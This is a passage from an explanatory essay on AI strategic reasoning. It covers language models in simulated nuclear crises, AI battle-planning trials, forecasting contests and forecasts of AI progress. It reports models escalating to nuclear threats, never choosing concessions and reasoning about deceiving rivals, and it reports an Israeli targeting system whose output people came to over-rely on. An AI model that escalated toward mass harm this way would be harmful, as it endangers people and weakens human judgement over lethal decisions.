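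The models plainly attempted abduction, looking for explanations of their rivals' behaviour. One wrote that its rival's mismatched signals suggested either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and that it should assume deception. In another game, GPT-5.2 faced similar behaviour from Claude and concluded instead that Claude could not predict or control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude's behaviour was a deliberate strategy and that GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto Claude. It is unclear how often the models settle on the right explanation.

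The models were also very willing to escalate. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe, and only 18% of the time when the action was at least a tactical strike. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. Strategic nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, adds that the models showed little horror at the prospect, although they had been reminded how devastating it would be.

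The games' design may explain some of this aggression. Every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, so a compromise could not count as a success for both countries, even if both preferred it to war. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it often wrote about using its unpredictability, but Claude did the same in 14% of its turns, including when it played that leader.

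The effect of deadlines is uncertain too. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in its eight deadline games. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

No people played, so the simulation can't show whether human leaders would have escalated less under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The 21 games between two fictional states show how three models reason about an opponent when someone has already defined winning, but they can't show how a model would handle allies, a parliament or a mediator.

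### Machine-made battle plans

Hunter and Bowen were answering optimists, including Payne. Years earlier, he and Kareem Ayoub had argued that AI did not have to be general to change strategy. They expected narrow, modular AI, with each module built for one environment, to disrupt the balance of power very soon, and treated general AI as a more distant prospect.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a module that picks targets can change a war without any grasp of what the war is for. *Neocentaur* gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that supplied an almost endless list of targets in Gaza. People were supposed to check its output but came to rely on it instead, which in the paper's view arguably led to more violence than would otherwise have occurred. Lavender's effect was profound, but it isn't evidence that the system had strategic skill.

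Military planning aids come closer to testing skill. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started a programme called SCEPTER to build something like a chess engine for planning operations. Its manager, Aaron Kofford, told Breaking Defense that it was "a pretty crazy idea", because a chess player has a short list of legal moves and a commander has no list at all. The three contractors each tried to make the list manageable:

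- Charles River Analytics combined human rules of thumb with machine learning, so that each could correct the other.
- Parallax Advanced Research had military experts draw flowcharts of events and possible responses. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one with almost a thousand events, and the program then explored it over and over to find good paths.
- BAE Systems ran detailed military simulators, which are too slow for millions of practice games, and used the results to train simplified copies that run much faster.

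The methods used in war, diplomacy and business all depend on experts to decide what a simulator can leave out. If they get this wrong, a search can pick plans that look good only because of the simulator's mistakes, as can also happen with game simulators written by language models. Suppose that all the available plans are equally good and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will seem about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem about 3.2 points better. A faster machine can compare more plans, so it needs a more accurate simulator. DARPA's answer was to have military planners judge whether the output was useful.

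The US Air Force has published figures from trials called DASH, in which AI tools and military staff solved the same planning problems. In the second trial, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The general who gave these figures warned that not all the AI tools' plans were fully viable.

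The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out that the official account was more enthusiastic. The U.S. Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. It also said that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that one adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, someone would have to find the 1,800 invalid plans in a set of 6,000.

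Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third trial, held in September 2025, the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human staff. The staff took around 19 minutes, while the AI tools could produce plans in under one. The problems included rebasing aircraft and planning long-range strikes, and the tools had to consider risk, fuel, timing and routes.

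Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The organisers chose problems outside the staff's normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of the staff knew air operations, but the scenarios also involved ships and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new documents that an hour-long test could draw on, and people forgot or misremembered some of the details. The 97% figure came from one tool, whose developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that the tool could process them.

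The comparison therefore measures memory and speed with unfamiliar data at least as much as it measures planning. Those are still real advantages in a war, where staffs have to absorb new information quickly. But a valid plan is only one that could work, and the percentage doesn't show how it would do against an enemy who noticed it and responded. The simulation couldn't include weather either, so people had to announce closed airfields and delays themselves.

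Writing such plans is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for reaching an executable plan. In January 2026 the officer in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a 2026 review, covers 20 studies, none of which reached field testing or operational use either.

### Predicting events that nobody designed

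Forecasting contests use real events, so they avoid the suspicion that a designer built the answer into the test. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems estimate the probability of such events over a season. One question in the summer of 2026 asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. On September 5th, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, the first win for an AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

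A forecaster needs no simulator, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A good scoring rule also rewards honesty. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating the forecast to 90% raises the average penalty to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

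Luck matters a great deal in a single season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the previous cup, which had only about fifty questions. In a larger Metaculus comparison in early 2026, with 173 bots and 297 questions, human professionals kept a narrow lead. These results suggest that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now about equal.

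In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen still thinks that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but he now believes judgement matters less than he used to think, because people often use it as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. An AI can read election results in Amharic or monitor Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, and in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. Some of what looks like strategic judgement in a general or a chief executive may be the same kind of shortcut.

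Forecasting is only part of strategy, though, because a forecaster doesn't act. Suppose a company would gain $4 million from a price cut if its rival held its price, and lose $3 million if the rival matched the cut. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that the rival will cut its price this year. The company might calculate an average gain of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = $1.9 million and go ahead. But the forecast isn't conditional on the company cutting its own price. If the rival would match a cut 80% of the time, the company should expect to lose 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = $1.6 million.

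The company needs a *conditional* forecast, which gives the chance of one event if another happens. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top human forecasters at conditional forecasting.

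Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Rivals may often cut prices in the same year because demand has fallen for both. A forecast that one cut usually accompanies another would then be correct, but it wouldn't show how a rival would respond to a cut made while demand was steady. A company can answer that causal question only by understanding what its rival wants.

Financial results offer some evidence about competition, since a trader on a prediction market profits only when others have misjudged the odds. FutureSearch, a company whose AI looks for such mistakes, made 6% in about three months on a portfolio of $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which the Hindustan Times ranks as the sixth-best return in the history of the Kalshi market. Such an extreme result is weak evidence of typical performance, because the many traders who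 lost similar sums go unreported. A small trader can also treat the market price as given, whereas an airline that cuts fares on a route with one competitor has to consider how its decision will change what the competitor does.

Companies already pay for such forecasts. Mantic, another forecasting firm, supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulators might act, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The AI estimates what regulators will do, and the company's managers decide how to respond.

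### Simulators, scores and repetitions

The methods that produced the specialist AIs face three obstacles in strategy outside games, and a setting can have one of them without the others. The table compares some of the cases above with Stratego.

| Setting | Exact simulator | Agreed score | Many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Yes | Yes | Yes, 163 million games for Ataraxos |
| Payne's nuclear crises | Yes, of an invented world | Yes, chosen by the designer | Possible, but the models had no training at it |
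| DASH planning problems | Partial | Only for whether a plan could work | Possible with invented problems |
| Forecasting contests | No | Yes | Yes, including past questions |
| A price war | No | Partly, since profits this year and in ten years may conflict | Few |
| A real war | No | No | Very few |

General-purpose models largely do not need an exact simulator. AlphaZero needed one to start learning, whereas the models in Payne's games and the forecasting systems began with what they had learned from text. They may still plan better with a simulator.

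Language models can partly make up for the lack of repetitions by drawing on written accounts of thousands of wars, negotiations and business failures. Forecasting companies also have bots practise on past events. They give a bot only the information available before the event, see what it predicts, change its instructions, and run it again with its memory wiped. Human forecasters can't practise this way on, say, a past election, because they remember the result.

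That method works because a forecast in a contest rarely affects the event. It doesn't work for decisions, because the record of a past crisis shows only what followed the choice the leaders made.

The lack of an agreed score is a problem for general-purpose models too, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Two ministers who agree on every fact about a war may disagree about whether a province was worth 50,000 lives. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that, with military AI, it is easy to measure whether decisions have become faster but hard to measure whether they have become better. Accordingly, the DASH figures are clearer on speed than on quality.

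A government can supply its own aims, as users already do when they give a model a task. The model could then compare plans by those aims, and evaluators could run a trial to check whether it followed them. But aims in war and diplomacy are seldom complete enough to settle every trade-off in advance, and they change as losses and spending rise. Human commanders have no agreed score either, so the lack of one doesn't show that a model would choose worse than they do. But without one, nobody can train a model on millions of scored wars, or use a 20-game match like the one between Ataraxos and Niemeijer to settle whether the model or the commander chooses better.

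## How soon: forecasts and their record

How soon general strategic reasoning arrives depends on the degree of generality. Degree 1, one method retrained for each game, arrived with AlphaZero in 2017. Language models have reached degree 2 in breadth, but specialists are still far better at chess, StarCraft and Slay the Spire. The open questions are when one model will play known games as well as the best humans, when it will pick up almost any new game as well as a person does (degree 3), and when it will choose well where nobody has written down the rules and payoffs (degree 4). Researchers have forecast parts of this progress for a decade, so some forecasts are old enough to check.

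### What researchers expected in 2016

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind (2026), many experts had thought such a win was still a decade away. Two months after the match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began asking machine-learning researchers when AI would manage 32 other tasks, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey had 352 respondents, but only a few dozen of them were asked about each task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

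Some respondents named the year by which a task had an even chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, such as ten years ahead. The two kinds of answer should agree but often didn't. In the table, the first column of figures combines both kinds. The second uses only the answers that named a year, as listed by Levermore (2023), who later scored the forecasts. The third gives the median dates from a 2022 repeat of the survey, which Scott Alexander compares with the original in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

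| Task | Years from 2016, both forms | Years from 2016, named a year | 2022 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 | 5 | 2025 | Disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 10 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Match a novice at a random new game within ten minutes | 12.4 | 10 | 2032 | Disputed |
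| Beat the best Go players after a human-sized number of games | 17.6 | 8.5 | 2032 | Unmet in 2023 |

Changing the form of the question moved the median date for Go from about 2025 to about 2034. A median date from such a survey is therefore only a rough guide even to what the respondents believed.

### Where the wording leaves room for argument

Poker is the clearest success among the forecasts. The respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone by about 2020, and Pluribus beat professionals in 2019. Pluribus never entered a tournament, where a player's losses carry over from one hand to the next, but Alexander reports that all three judges accepted its win as meeting the milestone.

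StarCraft is harder to settle. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019, about three years before the median date, but that doesn't show it could beat the very best players half the time, as the milestone requires. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording from a later survey, which also requires the system to play from a video of the screen. AlphaStar received information directly from the game's software. Levermore changed his verdict on StarCraft within days of publishing his review and now counts the milestone as unmet, according to a note at Rethink Priorities. The definition of "feasible" adds to the uncertainty, because a lab might have been able to meet the milestone within a year without trying to.

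The Atari task requires a program to beat professional testers at every game. MuZero set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games in 2019, but a program can have a high average and still play some games badly. Levermore and Alexander both counted the task as unmet.

The Go task tests how efficiently a system learns. The survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaZero trained on 420 times as many. Cheaper computing makes it easier to play millions of games, so labs have had little reason to train on fewer.

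The milestone closest to general strategic skill is playing a random new game. The system may train on other games, but it gets less than ten minutes of game time with a randomly selected one, "including difficult ones". The leading models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new to them, don't settle whether this milestone was met about two years earlier than forecast. Those games are short and turn-based, with simple graphics, whereas a game picked at random from a shop would often be fast and 3D. "Game time" is also ambiguous, because a model can think for an hour while a turn-based game stands still.

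### How well the experts did

Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. The experts' Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or if they had shortened every estimate by the same factor. Shuffling their dates among the tasks also made the score much worse (0.31), so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. But they were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about writing and code.

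The 2022 survey undermines confidence in that record. A new group of researchers answered the same questions, including some about tasks that AI had already done. Their median date for poker was 2027, eight years after Pluribus. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that people who have no detailed model of a task guess a delay that sounds reasonable for its difficulty, whatever the current year. Six years sounds reasonable for something moderately hard. That guess may have been about right in 2016, when the task was six years away, and badly wrong in 2022, when it was months away. If he is right, the good score in 2016 was partly luck.

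### Forecasts since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of more recent forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

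Forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

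Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the conclusion. But he scored numerical forecasts that people had made in advance, and his own two clear misses both underestimated the pace of progress. He also notes that the cautious majority correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

A different group did well in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scores survey forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were seven points too high on a software-fixing test and 20 points too low on a hacking test. The half who expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as the half who expected this later.

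That last result limits what the scoring can show. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when general ability will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests measure. The forecasts that Todd and Epoch AI scored were also mainly about mathematics, software and revenue, and none was about a game with several independent players.

### Predictions and bets about games

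AI has improved at games a little faster this year than Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, expected. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she scores predictions she made in January. She had given an 80% chance that a model with only general-purpose software around it would play Pokémon, or something equally hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours.

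She had given a 20% chance that a model would match a top player who had spent 50 hours on Slay the Spire 2, given similar practice and no guides. That had not happened by August. GPT-6 Astra later won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. This suggests that models are still some way from matching them, although Astra had less practice than the forecast allowed.

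For known games, the remaining gap is easiest to see in chess. In mid-2025, a market listed on Manifold's *Will an AI be able to beat ascension 0* (2025) gave a 55% chance that an AI made by OpenAI would beat a super grandmaster by 2028. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. Super grandmasters are rated about 2700, and the best language model plays at about 2130, so it should score about 4% of the points against one. But the market's title doesn't limit the AI to language models, and OpenAI could probably train a specialist chess AI that would win easily.

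Manifold also has a bet on something close to degree 3, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*. The games include shooters, strategy games, flight simulators and other types. Programmers get a few days to connect the AI to each game, but it can't practise beforehand. It has to play at least as well as an amateur who hasn't practised either, and then improve at least about a tenth as fast. It has to succeed at more than half the games.

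Traders on Manifold gave this a 65% chance in January 2025. The price fell to 57% by that December and 47% in April 2026. Most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came after that, so the April price doesn't reflect it. Even then, traders argued less about whether models could work out a game's rules than about what would count. Some doubted that a language model could react fast enough in a shooter. Others asked whether the connecting software would be allowed to supply the enemies' coordinates, which would remove much of the difficulty of reading the screen.

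A companion market lets the AI train on each game by self-play, so it is a bet on degree 1. In mid-2025, a page listing both markets showed the one that allows practice at 76% and the one that doesn't at 47%. Bettors evidently thought that learning each game separately would remain much easier than playing it well without practice.

Some researchers are more sceptical. In a 2026 paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues write that when a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". An NYU Tandon article of the same title summarises their argument as being that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model.

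This was a fair description of models in 2025. *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* (Binksmith) describes a week in which seven AI agents, one running GPT-5, each had a computer and could choose their own games, and they won none. The description is now too strong as a general claim, because models have beaten small puzzle games and card games that were new to them. It may still hold for many commercial games, which are longer, faster and harder to see.

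### Broad capability: 2050 or a few years?

Forecasts for degree 4 are indirect, because surveys cover work in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel polled in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

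Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that was 80%. If AGI does come this century, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The definition is also stricter than strategic skill requires, since a system could advise generals and negotiators very well and still not meet it because it was a poor film editor. The definition could also be too loose, since the occupations include few people who run wars, and being better than nine in ten professionals may not be enough against the best opponents.

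The panel's short-term forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The research group METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of just over three hours while the survey was still open. In an earlier wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, respondents expected models to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

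This makes it reasonable to bring the panel's long-range dates forward somewhat, but how far is unclear because the last occupations to be automated may resemble neither programming nor mathematics. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier, but the median date for machines that can do every *occupation* was 2116.

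Many people close to the technology expect broad capability much sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* collects similar statements, including one by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted only that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI has come close to such a claim by referring to an "AGI era".

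They give two main reasons. Todd's is that progress comes from four independent sources: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking when the model is used, and better software around it. He argued in 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

The other reason is that AI may speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's measurements to estimate when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. In the project's scenario *AI 2027*, automated programming leads to automated AI research and then to rapid gains in everything else. Todd reports the project's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. Cotra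 thinks an explosive speed-up could still begin in 2026.

Optimism helps company leaders attract investors and staff. But they also see unreleased models, and in Todd's review their forecasts did better than the outsiders'. Their record covers predictions a year or two ahead, in fields where a program or a customer soon shows whether the AI has succeeded. Faster AI research would not supply wars or negotiations with scored outcomes for AI to learn from. It might produce methods that need fewer examples, but nobody has shown this yet.

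Forecasters also change their dates in response to the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the published estimates of named people. During 2025, Todd was the only one who moved his date earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so these shared swings suggest that the group overreacts to recent events.

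### What a trend line can support

A steep rise in a benchmark score may come from steady progress. If a model's odds of success double every three months, a score of 2% becomes about 4% in that time, a gain that is easy to overlook, while a score of 50% becomes 67%. Todd thinks he misjudged several forecasts partly because he didn't realize that early gains of a point or two could be as significant as later gains of ten. ARC-AGI-3's rise from under 1% to 100% in nine months was very fast even when measured in odds, but the test can't measure progress beyond 100%.

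The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between easy and hard settings. Suppose a model wins half its games at the easy setting and 1% at the hard one, and its odds of winning at each double every three months. After a year, it wins 94% and 14%. The easy setting now looks solved and the hard one still looks out of reach, though the odds have grown sixteenfold at both. After another year, the model wins 72% at the hard setting. The best models' results at the original Slay the Spire, over 90% at the base difficulty and at most 20% at the hardest, would fit this pattern.

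The results would also fit a less hopeful explanation, in which the hard setting needs a skill that isn't improving. Only repeated measurements at the hard setting can distinguish the two explanations, so a trend from the easy setting is poor evidence for a forecast date. Ratings that compare models only with each other, such as those for Blood on the Clocktower, are also poor evidence because they don't show how the models compare with a good human player.

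A test also becomes less informative once developers train for it. According to Epoch AI, many labs optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing test in its survey, and some employ people to raise the score. This work can improve real skill, but scores then rise faster than ability at tasks nobody is targeting. Keeping a test private reduces this problem. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes a new set of handwritten text games, mostly unpublished, each of which at least one person has beaten. Scores on such games would be better evidence of degree 3 than scores on well-known games.

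Cotra points out that nearly all these forecasts, including her own, are biased toward milestones that are easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. She expected organising a wedding to be much harder for AI than solving an Olympiad problem, and in August the wedding was still clearly out of reach. Trend lines are therefore most useful for known games and for new games with clear rules, where someone can measure the same skill every few months. Price wars and peace negotiations have no series of scores to extend, so a forecast has to assume that skill will carry over from tasks that do have scores.
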